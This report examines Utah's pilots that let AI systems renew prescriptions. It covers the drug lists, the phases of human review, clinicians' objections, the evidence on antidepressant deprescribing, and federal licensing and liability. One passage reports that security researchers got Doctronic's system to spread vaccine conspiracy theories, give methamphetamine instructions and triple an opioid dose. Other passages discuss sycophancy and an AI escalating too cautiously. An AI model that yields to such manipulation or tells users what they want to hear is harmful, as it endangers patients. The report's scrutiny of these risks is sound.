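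Utah also removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. Flecainide controls an irregular heartbeat but can itself cause a dangerous one. Butalbital, which was listed as part of a headache remedy, is a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Including it was odd, because Doctronic had said the program would focus on drugs "with low abuse potential".

Doctors and pharmacists reviewed the formulary before the launch and cut several riskier drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, but they left flecainide on the list. The department recommended removing it in May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs on the list. This supports the Medical Licensing Board's argument that the state should have consulted it earlier.

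The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for other drugs that remained on the list:

| Drugs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results |
| Steroids such as prednisone | No AI renewal of short courses, and regular physician visits for long-term use |
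| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

It is unclear how many of these rules are in force. The FAQ lists only the new phase-one rule and the two removals as contract changes, while the slides for the board mention a clarified process for "certain drugs".

The state's hardest decision was whether to require medical records for renewals. In the department's own example, Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed an antidepressant, but not that a doctor has since diagnosed the patient with bipolar disorder. Officials considered forbidding renewals unless Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. They rejected this because many of the people the pilot is meant to help have no regular doctor. By one estimate, 22% of adults in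 Utah don't have one.

Instead, they recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of those options on their first or second visit and record the reason if they decline. Patients who decline could still get their renewal. The state would learn why they don't share their records, but the AI would still know little about them. Officials later listed better requirements on health records among their improvements to the pilot, so they seem to have adopted at least part of the recommendation.

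Practicing or former clinicians and an advisory network now review each new clinical proposal before the board's AI working group sees it. The company then revises its plan, usually several times. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

This gives the board the early look it asked for, though still no veto.

### The autumn pilots and the worry about expanding scope

In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, along with a new healthcare branch of the Utah Department of Commerce's Pro-Human AI Initiative. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan physical therapy for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and other organs. The third pilot, Nolla Health's for acne, involves first prescriptions, which is why ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) emphasized it. Vaidya's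 *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reported that all three could eventually run without a human reviewing each case beforehand.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, had warned in the spring about this kind of growth, often called scope creep. After people say yes to one use of AI, she told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), they soon find they have let in "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". She also considered most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk. The state's slides list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group, so she isn't simply an outside critic.

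Her warning covers two problems. One is that a state may keep approving new uses before it understands the first one. Utah has done this to some extent. It announced the acne pilot nine months after a program limited to renewals, when it had published no results from AI renewals issued without prior review. But officials made separate agreements for the new pilots instead of extending the old permission, and the acne and physical therapy pilots have stricter checks than Doctronic's.

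A company may also change its product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, a risk that Mello raised in JAMA Health Forum, according to TechTarget. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, has already told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered many of the AI's escalations overly cautious. If the AI approved all of those cases, its recommendation rate would rise from 72% to about 81%.

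A system tuned to approve more cases would need new testing, because the 91% agreement rate comes from an AI that passed its doubtful cases to a physician. Approving more of those cases could lead to more mistakes. The office has said it is in no hurry for the AI to become less cautious. Pavelle also hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. So far, the state has announced only cuts to Doctronic's drug list.

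### Where Doctronic stands now

Doctronic's first term ran until 24 October 2026, and the office had to decide on any extension by then. Bruce still included Doctronic among Utah's pilots on 9 October, but no report of an extension had appeared by early December.

An extension seems likely. Officials had defended the pilot against the board and rewritten the rule for leaving the first phase, and they would have had little reason to do either if they planned to close the pilot in October. If they let it lapse, Doctronic's AI lost its legal protection that day and the company owed the state a final report by about 23 November. Doctronic could perhaps have continued with a physician making every decision, because a licensed doctor may use software to help prepare a prescription renewal.

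Fierce Healthcare published the most recent account of the pilot's progress, reporting that it was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. The article probably dates from the summer, because it mentions the board's working group, which members were still discussing on 18 June. It says Doctronic would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the contract reserves sampling for the third.

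Doctronic may therefore have spent its whole first year with physicians approving every renewal. Legion has to complete only 250 requests in total before its AI can send renewals without prior review, although it needs a higher rate of agreement than Doctronic. If Legion opens on schedule and attracts patients quickly, Utah's first AI renewals without prior review could be for antidepressants.

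## What do doctors object to, and what are the replies?

Doctors who object to AI renewals in Utah doubt that the service will reach the people who most need care. They worry that software will miss patients who are getting worse and keep others on drugs they could stop. They also want better evidence before an AI works without prior review. Legion Health and the state reply that delays harm patients too, and that doctors themselves often renew prescriptions with little review. Research on ordinary renewals largely supports the point about doctors, but it doesn't show that an AI would do better.

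The most detailed criticism of Legion's plan comes from two psychiatrists Hart interviewed in April, Brent Kious of the University of Utah and John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and teaches at Harvard. Most other critics were discussing Doctronic, whose AI renews far more kinds of drugs.

### Whether faster renewals improve access

The state bases its case on the shortage of mental health care, which leaves up to 500,000 Utah residents without adequate access. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, faster renewals prevent "avoidable mental health deterioration" and leave clinicians more time for complex patients. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that the company considers the service critical to expanding access for hundreds of thousands of people in shortage areas.

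Kious suspects that Legion's AI "will not increase access for those who are most in need of care". The AI can only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, so it cannot help a depressed person in a rural county who has never been able to see one. The 500,000 figure therefore describes Utah's shortage, not the number of people Legion could help. Officials have not published an estimate of how many of those residents already take a drug on Legion's list.

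Some patients have a prescription but are between doctors. Suppose Maria, the invented patient on sertraline, loses her family doctor to retirement. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its May memorandum on Doctronic that a new patient in Utah may wait several weeks or months for an appointment. Legion could refill Maria's prescription while she looks for another doctor, but she must check in with a clinician within six months. If one of Legion's own clinicians can do that check-in, Legion could keep supplying her for longer.

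The same rule limits the benefit for patients who do have a doctor. If Maria sees her doctor every six months, the doctor can authorize six months of tablets at each visit, so she needs no renewal in between. The AI would help if the doctor had authorized too few refills, or if Maria missed an appointment and could not get a reply from the office.

Whether Legion saves a patient money also depends on the alternative. At the advertised $19 a month, six months of Legion costs $114. A patient whose doctor renews for free would save nothing. Even a patient with no doctor might pay less for a single $39 video visit through Doctronic, if the physician authorized a six-month supply.

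The claim about freeing clinicians' time depends on how much work a renewal takes now. If Kious is right that most psychiatrists will renew for free and without an appointment, it is probably not much. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, described renewals as a burden in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, her March 2026 analysis of Doctronic's pilot in JAMA Health Forum. She wrote that patients who email for a renewal are asking for unpaid work that adds to "an already crushing administrative load".

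The amount of clinician time saved depends on what each AI renewal replaces. If a renewal takes a clinician two minutes, 100,000 AI renewals a year would save about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time clinicians. If each renewal replaced a 15-minute appointment, the saving would be 25,000 hours, or the work of about 15 clinicians. Kious's account fits the smaller figure better. Legion will save little clinical time at first, because its clinicians have to check each of the first 1,250 requests.

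Legion's service looks more like a convenience for people already in treatment than a remedy for the shortage. That convenience has some value, particularly for a patient about to run out of tablets. But the state has yet to show that renewals are what keeps Utah clinicians from seeing more patients.

### What a clinician might notice

Reviewing a renewal request can reveal that a patient has relapsed, developed a side effect or begun to think about suicide. Kious listed several ways a chatbot could miss these problems. It might not ask the right question, or the patient might not recognize a symptom as a side effect. Some patients would answer inaccurately, and some would give whatever answers got them the drug fastest.

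Kious acknowledged that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report about themselves. But a psychiatrist also notices what a patient leaves out and how they come across. If Maria types that she is fine, the AI has only her words. On a video call, a psychiatrist might see that she has lost weight, speaks slowly and is sitting in a dark room at noon.

State officials have conceded part of this argument. In the same memorandum, the Department of Commerce wrote that a clinician in urgent care can observe a patient's demeanor, which a text-based AI cannot do directly. It added that long-term treatment depends on knowing what has changed since the last prescription, including the patient's "mood stability", and that neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably captures these changes. The memorandum was about Doctronic, but the point applies at least as strongly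 to a service that renews only psychiatric drugs.

MacWaters replied that all remote care carries some risk, even when humans provide all of it. That is true. A doctor who renews a prescription from an email, like the AI, doesn't see the patient's face. A fair test would compare Legion's AI with how clinicians renew antidepressants now, which may involve no conversation.

Good numbers for that comparison are hard to find. Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) noted in *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* that patients take most medicines on renewed prescriptions, yet few researchers have studied how doctors renew them. In their subtitle, they ask whether renewal is a "therapeutic decision or technical task". They began their study by shadowing five physicians at public health centers in Kirkkonummi, Finland.

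Interviews with family doctors suggest that renewing an antidepressant prescription is often a technical task. Most of the doctors interviewed for *‘Never change a winning team’* let patients request a repeat antidepressant prescription without an appointment. Some renewed antidepressants in bulk with a patient's other long-term drugs, without reviewing whether the patient still needed the antidepressant. One doctor called the routine "a convenience for both parties". The interviews can't establish what percentage of renewals happen this way, and Utah psychiatrists may be more careful than these family doctors.

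Utah's pharmacists can already supply some drugs with even less information. If a patient's usual drug is on file at the pharmacy and is not a controlled substance, state rules let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. The refill can cover 30 days or match the last quantity dispensed. The Department of Commerce used this rule as a precedent for Doctronic, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect. A local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may have known them for years.

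People other than doctors can also catch problems when they review renewal requests properly. *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021) describes a clinic where 35 final-year pharmacy students reviewed requests before passing them to the doctors. The students made 184 recommendations for improving patients' treatment, and the doctors accepted 128 (70%).

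This result supports the doctors' claim that a renewal is a real clinical decision, since a careful review of the requests led to over a hundred changes that the doctors thought worth making. It also shows that the reviewer need not be a doctor. But the students worked inside the patients' own clinic and sent every request on to a doctor, whereas Legion's AI may know little about a new patient and will eventually decide without prior review. Prudencio and Kim measured how often doctors accepted the students' advice, so we don't know how many problems the students missed.

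Many clinics let nurses or pharmacists renew prescriptions under written protocols, which are the closest human equivalent to Legion's rules. *Clinical pharmacist prescriber in primary care in Slovenia* describes a more ambitious version, tested in a study that ended in June 2025. Pharmacists at four sites reviewed patients' medications and prescribed additional drugs under a written agreement, working with the patients' family doctors. The 119 patients were 72 years old on average and had already been diagnosed with a chronic condition. Their average quality-of-life score started at 63.6 out of 100 and rose over the six months.

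Researchers did not assign patients at random, so how much of that improvement came from the pharmacists is hard to tell. The pharmacists also offered a broader service than Legion's AI does. They could change a patient's treatment and discuss it with the doctor, while the AI can only renew an existing prescription or refer the patient. Evidence that trained people do well with written rules is therefore weak support for letting software use them.

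Legion's AI could check on patients more often than happens today. Someone with five refills left can collect them all without anybody asking about suicidal thoughts, but the AI is supposed to ask at every renewal. If Legion renews one month's supply at a time, a patient would answer those questions 12 times a year. That would be an improvement only if patients answer honestly and a clinician responds quickly when they report something alarming.

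Kious doubts the first condition. Kious said patients can mislead a human too, but a chatbot may make it easier for them to change their answers until they get the drug. Legion could make this much harder by sending any second attempt to a clinician, along with the answers from the first.

Mello raised a related worry about Doctronic. Doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems, according to a summary of *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The objection is weaker for Legion because of its six-month check-in. A patient who follows that rule will see a clinician about as often as many people on a stable dose do now.

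### Too long on a drug, or suddenly without one

Kious told Hart that automatic renewals could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, with some patients taking drugs for longer than they need. Torous made a similar point. Some people benefit from staying on a psychiatric drug for years, while others would do better to reduce it or stop, and somebody has to work out which group a patient is in.

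Research from other countries supports the concern. According to *A Digital Intervention for Primary Care Practitioners to Support Antidepressant Discontinuation*, about 40% of people taking antidepressants in England have done so for at least two years. Surveys suggest that a third to a half of long-term users have no evidence-based reason to continue. The plan for an Australian trial, *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care*, cites data in which 46% of people who started an antidepressant stayed on it longer than recommended and the median prescription lasted five years.

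Guidelines recommend much shorter treatment for many patients, with the drug continued for six months after recovery from a first or second episode of depression, according to *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*. People with a longer history of depression may have good reason to continue taking the drug. Without such a reason, staying on it can lead to years of sexual problems, weight gain or emotional numbness. *Predicting intentions towards long-term antidepressant use* lists further risks for people over 65, including falls, seizures and strokes.

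Legion's rules do little to identify these patients. The published reasons for escalation cover problems such as worsening symptoms, severe side effects or signs of mania, but not a patient who has been well long enough that it may be time to stop. Maria has taken sertraline for two years and feels fine. If this was her first episode and she recovered within a few months, a doctor following the guidelines would at least raise the possibility of coming off it. The AI would renew the drug because she is stable and has no complaints.

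This concern is more likely to matter because Legion accepts only stable patients, a group that includes many people who could try stopping their medication. The company also has a financial reason not to suggest stopping, since a patient who stops the drug no longer needs a $19 subscription. A clinician could bring it up at the required check-in, but Legion's published terms don't require the clinician to discuss it.

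Doctors have not done well at this either. *Predicting intentions* reports that few long-term users in the UK have a review consultation, although national guidelines call for one, and that the share reviewed each year falls as treatment continues. Doctors are sometimes reluctant to withdraw a drug from someone who seems well, and many patients don't want to try stopping.

Reminding family doctors to review their long-term antidepressant users does not seem to be enough. In studies that tried this, only 6% to 8% of patients stopped taking the drugs, which was no better than usual care. But *Patient factors associated with SSRI dose for depression treatment in general practice* cites evidence that face-to-face reviews with a doctor did reduce prescribing. The difference may lie in what happens after the reminder, because a proper conversation about stopping takes time, and a patient who agrees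 will need a plan for lowering the dose and someone to call if symptoms return.

This evidence weakens the overprescribing objection without removing it. Requiring a busy clinician to click "approve" would probably do little to help Maria stop sertraline, so she may lose little when an AI approves her refills instead. But she could lose the occasional appointment at which a doctor asks whether she still needs the drug.

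A patient who runs out of an antidepressant faces more immediate dangers. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the patient may also relapse. In trials that randomly assign long-term users to continue or stop, those who stop generally relapse more often, even when they lower the dose gradually. A patient who runs out because a doctor's office didn't return a call can't lower the dose gradually. In December, Constantin quoted MacWaters as saying that when a drug is working well, a routine refill "should be seamless and nearly instantaneous".

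The state's Department of Commerce has cited a much larger figure for the harm of missed medication, a 2014 estimate that failure to take drugs as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. That estimate covers all kinds of drugs, including those for heart disease and diabetes, and every reason for missing them, such as cost, forgetfulness and side effects. A quicker renewal removes only one of those reasons, and the department did not estimate how many of the deaths involve a delayed renewal.

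Some outside experts who have examined Utah's program expect a benefit. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on the Doctronic pilot in which researchers suggest that AI renewals could help people with chronic diseases keep taking their drugs, in carefully defined settings. In Utah, pharmacists' emergency refills already prevent some gaps in antidepressant treatment. Legion would be most useful to patients whose pharmacist won't provide an emergency refill, or who have used one and still can't reach a prescriber.

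Legion could reduce both harms by having the AI renew Maria's sertraline on time and, once she had been well for six months or more, ask whether she would like to discuss stopping with a clinician. The AI would not need to judge whether she should stop. Withholding tablets to force her into an appointment would risk the sudden break that doctors try to avoid. Utah could also count how many patients accept the offer to discuss stopping, which would show whether the service was helping people review their treatment or just prolonging it.

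### Thin evidence about a closed system

Kious thinks that AI renewals "could be safe in principle" but that their safety depends entirely on the details, few of which outsiders can see. "It feels a bit like alchemy right now," Kious told Hart. Without Legion's screening questions or the name of its AI model, a psychiatrist would have little basis for judging the service.

Torous doubts that any AI system today can understand all the circumstances behind a person's medication plan, and said "I would personally avoid it for now". Torous added that people whose treatment plan works should probably stay with the clinician who provides it. This is an opinion about AI in general, not a finding about Legion's system. Nobody has published a test of that system, so Legion has no more public evidence for its confidence than Torous has for doubting it.

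Torous also pointed to Doctronic. Within weeks of its launch, security researchers got its system to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, give instructions for making methamphetamine and triple a patient's opioid dose. Utah's pilots exclude opioids, so such a prescription should not have reached a pharmacy through the state program. But the tests showed that a determined user could get the system to break its rules. The more ordinary risk for Legion is that a patient with no security expertise will try to do the same to get more bupropion.

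Mello's analysis appeared in JAMA Health Forum on 19 March 2026, the same month Utah signed with Legion, and covered only Doctronic. Mello wrote that Doctronic's pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because the problems it was meant to address were real. Rural areas are short of clinicians, cuts to Medicaid and insurance subsidies will make visits harder to afford, and many long-term prescriptions change little from year to year. Mello also credited the pilot with real protections, including physician review of the early cases and a ban on using patients' data for other purposes.

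Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of the analysis, reports that there was little information about how well the system performed and no plan for an independent evaluation. Mello also found no plan to publish the results of Doctronic's own evaluation.

The state has since addressed much of Mello's criticism of Doctronic by releasing results from the first five months and starting an outside evaluation. The criticism now applies more to Legion than to Doctronic. By early December, Legion had no Utah results to release, and neither it nor the state had announced an independent evaluator for its pilot.

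In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that renewing a stable prescription is less risky than diagnosing a disease, and that the task is "ripe for automation". He was more worried about a process in which companies "define their own benchmarks", persuade officials to accept them, and study performance only after the product is in use.

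The state can partly answer that objection, since two agencies must approve a company's benchmarks and Legion's thresholds of 98% and 99% are demanding. Bressman would still want every company to pass the same tests, much as every doctor must meet similar requirements to get a license. Those tests would go beyond medical exams, which AI models now pass easily, and check for faults particular to AI, such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is an obvious danger in a service where nearly every user wants a refill approved.

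Bressman and several other experts who spoke to the Associated Press do not oppose AI prescribing outright, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). An August 2026 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, argues that current evidence may support using AI agents under human supervision in some settings but does not justify letting them prescribe by themselves. It also calls for pharmacists to oversee such systems and for testing at each place that uses them.

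Officials reply that they will get the evidence from a pilot. The Department of Commerce wrote in its memorandum that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe and effective AI renewals are. It argued that Doctronic's monitoring would help fill that gap.

This is a good argument for the first 250 requests to Legion, when a clinician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but a weaker one for the next 1,000. The state could learn most of the same things about the AI's decisions if clinicians also checked those renewals before they reached the pharmacy, though this would take some clinical time and slow the service. Patients would face less risk, and officials would have 1,250 checked decisions to examine before deciding whether the AI was ready to work without prior review.

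### What the medical associations want

The national associations with the most obvious interest in Legion's pilot are the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, and the American Psychiatric Association. Their statements have addressed Doctronic or AI prescribing in general.

The American Psychiatric Association is more open to pilots like Utah's. Its *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026), updated on 26 March, mentions Utah but neither company. The post describes prescribing as especially difficult in mental health because it depends on subtle changes in mood, behavior and circumstances that a questionnaire may not capture. One of its examples is telling bipolar disorder apart from borderline personality disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, which takes long observation and a good relationship with the patient.

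Legion's AI will not make those diagnoses, and its formulary leaves out the main drugs for bipolar disorder. But a patient whose doctor mistook bipolar disorder for depression could be taking an SSRI and qualify for a renewal. A clinician who saw that patient regularly could correct the mistake, while the AI has to rely on the original diagnosis.

The association wrote that "carefully designed pilot programs" can play an important role and proposed five safeguards. Legion's published terms meet some of them:

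| Safeguard the association wants | Legion's pilot |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of higher-risk decisions | Excludes the riskiest drugs and refers higher-risk patients to a clinician |
| Independent clinical validation before widespread use | None published |
| Openness about training data and the model's performance | Neither published |
| Clear liability for errors | The state has not waived patients' legal remedies |
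| Continuous monitoring after launch | Monthly reports and a random sample of cases |

A service with a few hundred patients in one state is not "widespread", so the association's wording may not cover Legion's current service. But the company plans to expand. Hart found that its refill website promised the service "nationwide 2026", and MacWaters has suggested that it will be in every state "very very quickly". Satisfying the association would require an independent study before that expansion.

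The AMA has been more critical. Its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to Doctronic's launch in January by saying that patients are at risk whenever a clinical decision lacks proper physician oversight. He told Nolan (2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*) that even routine care requires the ability to "recognize when something isn't routine at all". Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Nolan that the state wanted to learn where AI could responsibly handle "low-risk interactions" and so reduce costs and widen access.

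Whyte also argued that a small error rate can do real harm when a system serves many people. Doctronic had advertised that its AI matched clinicians 99.2% of the time, a figure from its study of urgent care. If that rate applied to renewals, an AI handling 20,000 a year would differ from a clinician on about 160 of them. Most of these differences would probably be minor, but Whyte is right that one can't tell from a percentage alone how many are serious.

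In June 2026 the AMA's delegates considered three resolutions on the subject, including one titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) recommended replacing all three with a substitute, which it called a balanced approach that set some policy and left other questions for study.

The policy AMA delegates adopted sets conditions instead of a ban. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reported that the AMA will push for laws covering fully or partly autonomous AI, including in prescribing. Such a tool would have to work at the direction of the treating physician, preserve continuity of care, and have auditable data showing it is safe and effective.

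Legion's service would probably fail the first of those conditions. Maria's treating physician is her family doctor in Price, who would not direct the AI and might not know she had used it. The physician named on her renewal works with Legion and may never have met her. Legion could come closer to the AMA's position by offering the AI to doctors for use with their own patients, but that would be a different business from selling subscriptions to the public.

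The AMA's objection is partly about who may practice medicine, human or machine. At the same meeting, its delegates reaffirmed a pledge to "vigorously oppose" letting nurses with advanced training work independently of doctors in veterans' hospitals. Doctors have an income and a professional role to protect, but that doesn't make Whyte's argument about rare errors wrong. Kious, who thinks most psychiatrists would probably do renewals for free, also has doubts about letting AI do them.

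Some of Utah's large medical institutions have been more willing to take part in the state's wider AI effort. Bruce reported in October that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health had signed on, although that doesn't necessarily mean they support Legion's renewals. The AMA's delegates have asked for a study of how governments might regulate and license AI that performs clinical work, which suggests they haven't ruled out ever accepting it.

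## Does federal law allow it, and who is liable for harm?

Under federal law, a pharmacy needs an order from a licensed practitioner to dispense a prescription drug, and Utah can't waive that rule for Legion Health. Utah says a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every renewal. No court has ruled on whether that satisfies federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has shown no sign of challenging Utah's pilots. Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them, but courts haven't settled how to divide responsibility among an AI company and the clinicians and pharmacists involved.

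### Who may order a prescription drug

Under section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, certain drugs, including antidepressants, require a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer the drug", according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB238* (2025). The same section requires the prescriber to authorize any refills, so Legion's renewals need that authorization even if they are called "refills".

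States decide who gets a license, so a state that formally licensed an AI to prescribe could argue that the AI met the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner. Utah has not done that. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that its agreements do not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession. The state has only promised not to enforce some of its own rules. If the AI is the prescriber, the order doesn't come from a licensed practitioner.

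Section 503(b) governs dispensing, so a pharmacy could face liability before Legion does. Under the act, a drug dispensed without a valid prescription counts as "misbranded", which is a federal violation. A pharmacy that fills a renewal for Maria, the invented patient on sertraline, therefore has its own reason to care whether a physician really prescribed the drug.

### Whether the software is a medical device

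Even if a physician personally signed every renewal, Legion's software might need the FDA's permission as a medical device. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, says an AI bot is a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that offers only general wellness information is not a device. Deciding whether a patient with depression should continue sertraline looks much more like treatment than wellness advice.

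Congress has exempted some software, including certain tools that advise health professionals who can review the basis for the advice themselves. Legion could try to claim that exemption while a clinician checks each of the first 250 requests, but its argument would be much weaker once the AI sent renewals to pharmacies by itself.

Payne asked several lawyers about chatbots that give medical advice and about Doctronic's pilot. None of them was discussing Legion, but the same questions apply to its service:

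| Lawyer | Reading of federal law |
|---|---|
| Sara Gerke, University of Illinois | Utah and Doctronic probably did not comply with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Chris Robertson, Boston University | A product can practice medicine and still be a medical device |
| Daniel Aaron, University of Utah | The act exempts some software, but not autonomous AI |
| Daniel Zinsmaster, Dinsmore & Shohl | The FDA has sometimes deferred to the states when state law authorizes the conduct |

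These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the three professors discussed what the law requires, while Zinsmaster described how the FDA has used its discretion. Even Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, told Payne that the sandbox "has no bearing on the applicability of federal laws". The professors have the stronger legal argument, but it will have little immediate effect unless the FDA acts on it.

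Utah leaves federal compliance to the companies. Doctronic's contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," co-founder Adam Oskowitz said.

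The FDA's public position has been vague. Early in the year, it declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot because the matter was outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In May, it would not tell Payne whether federal regulation covers AI doctor chatbots. In July, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The AP described this as a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration.

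The FDA had published no further statement about Utah's pilots by early December. Its inaction isn't approval, and it could change its position under the same law. If it did, a company with a national business would have much more to lose than one with a few hundred patients in Utah.

The FDA has cleared one related product. In late June, the company UpDoc announced clearance for an AI that talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Manatt Health described it as the first clearance of a product that uses large language models to interact directly with patients. The clearance seems to conflict with the spokesperson's July statement, unless the FDA doesn't consider UpDoc's product a chatbot.

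UpDoc's AI may change doses, which Legion's may not, but only within limits set by the patient's own clinician. Legion's AI could renew a drug for a patient none of the company's clinicians has met. The FDA's clearance of UpDoc's AI makes it harder to argue that software for managing patients' drugs falls outside the agency's authority, and it shows that a company can get such a product through review.

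Legion might have a harder time because its patients have psychiatric conditions. Payne reported that in autumn 2025 the head of the FDA's device center said none of the roughly 1,200 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorized was for mental health. In August 2026, the AMA called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to its risk.

### Bills that would let AI prescribe

In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238 to address the licensing problem. The bill would add AI to the federal definition of a licensed practitioner, according to AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). The AI would qualify only if a state authorized it under a statute to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized the technology.

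Legion would probably fail the second condition, since it has announced no FDA authorization. It might meet the first, because a statute authorizes Utah's sandbox agreements. But that statute covers AI in general and doesn't mention prescribing, so a court could decide that Utah needed a more specific law.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It was referred to a House committee the day Schweikert introduced it, and as of April 2026 it had not moved since and had no cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* (2026). Identical bills failed in 2021 and 2023, according to the Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Congressman introduces bill that would allow AI to replace your doctor* (2025), an article on his website. This one will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

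In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create a federal version of Utah's sandbox. It would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm. The bill might not fully solve Legion's problem, because the licensed-practitioner rule is in a statute, and waiving agency regulations would not necessarily remove it.

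President Trump's December 2025 order on AI directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy, but it did not change who may prescribe. The law firm Sheppard Mullin considered Utah's pilot broadly consistent with the order but warned that more uniform federal standards could later conflict with the state's terms.

### What the physician's name means

Utah responds to the licensing problem by saying that a physician is the prescriber. According to the office's FAQ, a physician approves every refill, either personally or by setting the protocol the AI follows.

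Direct approval, in which a physician reads Maria's answers and signs her renewal, is easy to defend because the AI has only prepared the paperwork. Many of Legion's first 250 requests may fit this description, although the reviewer and the named physician could be different people.

From the 251st request onward, Utah has to rely on approval through a protocol. A physician might decide in advance that the AI may renew sertraline for stable adults with no warning signs, and the AI would apply that decision to Maria. Medicine has precedents for this, such as physicians' standing orders that let nurses give flu shots to people the physician never meets.

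But a nurse has a license and can use professional judgment when a patient doesn't fit the instructions. Legion's AI has no license, so Utah's argument depends on how much the physician decided beforehand. If the protocol sends every patient who reports a pregnancy to a clinician, the physician made that decision. But if a language model reads a long answer from Tom, the invented patient on escitalopram, and concludes that his spending spree is not a sign of mania, the model made the decision, even if the physician wrote "refer patients with mania" in the protocol. Legion hasn't disclosed how its system divides these decisions between the physician's rules and the model.

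The wording of Utah's documents also weakens the argument. Doctronic's contract allows the company to "authorize the renewal" using its AI, and it protects clinicians whose role is "solely" to be the named prescriber. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's agreement covers the use of AI "to authorize telehealth renewals". If the AI authorizes the renewal and the physician supplies a name, it is hard to argue that the physician prescribed the drug.

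Utah could reply that it waived its rules on unlicensed practice as a precaution, without conceding that the AI was practicing medicine. That is a reasonable legal position, but anyone challenging the pilot would probably quote those passages.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". Lawyers at Dinsmore also called this a main legal concern, because the software makes clinical judgments that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

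State officials have not settled on a long-term answer. In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah set out several possible models. In one, AI would work with a physician who oversees it. Another resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would provide continuing enforcement. According to the slides, people the state consulted asked it to examine unlicensed practice and liability, among other subjects.

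### Whom a patient could sue

Legion's agreement does not waive liability or legal remedies if a patient is harmed, according to the state's summary. The office's FAQ says that patients keep their ordinary malpractice claims and that companies may not broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm in their terms of use.

A patient with a right to sue may still not know who is responsible. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a doctor who signs a prescription normally is, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

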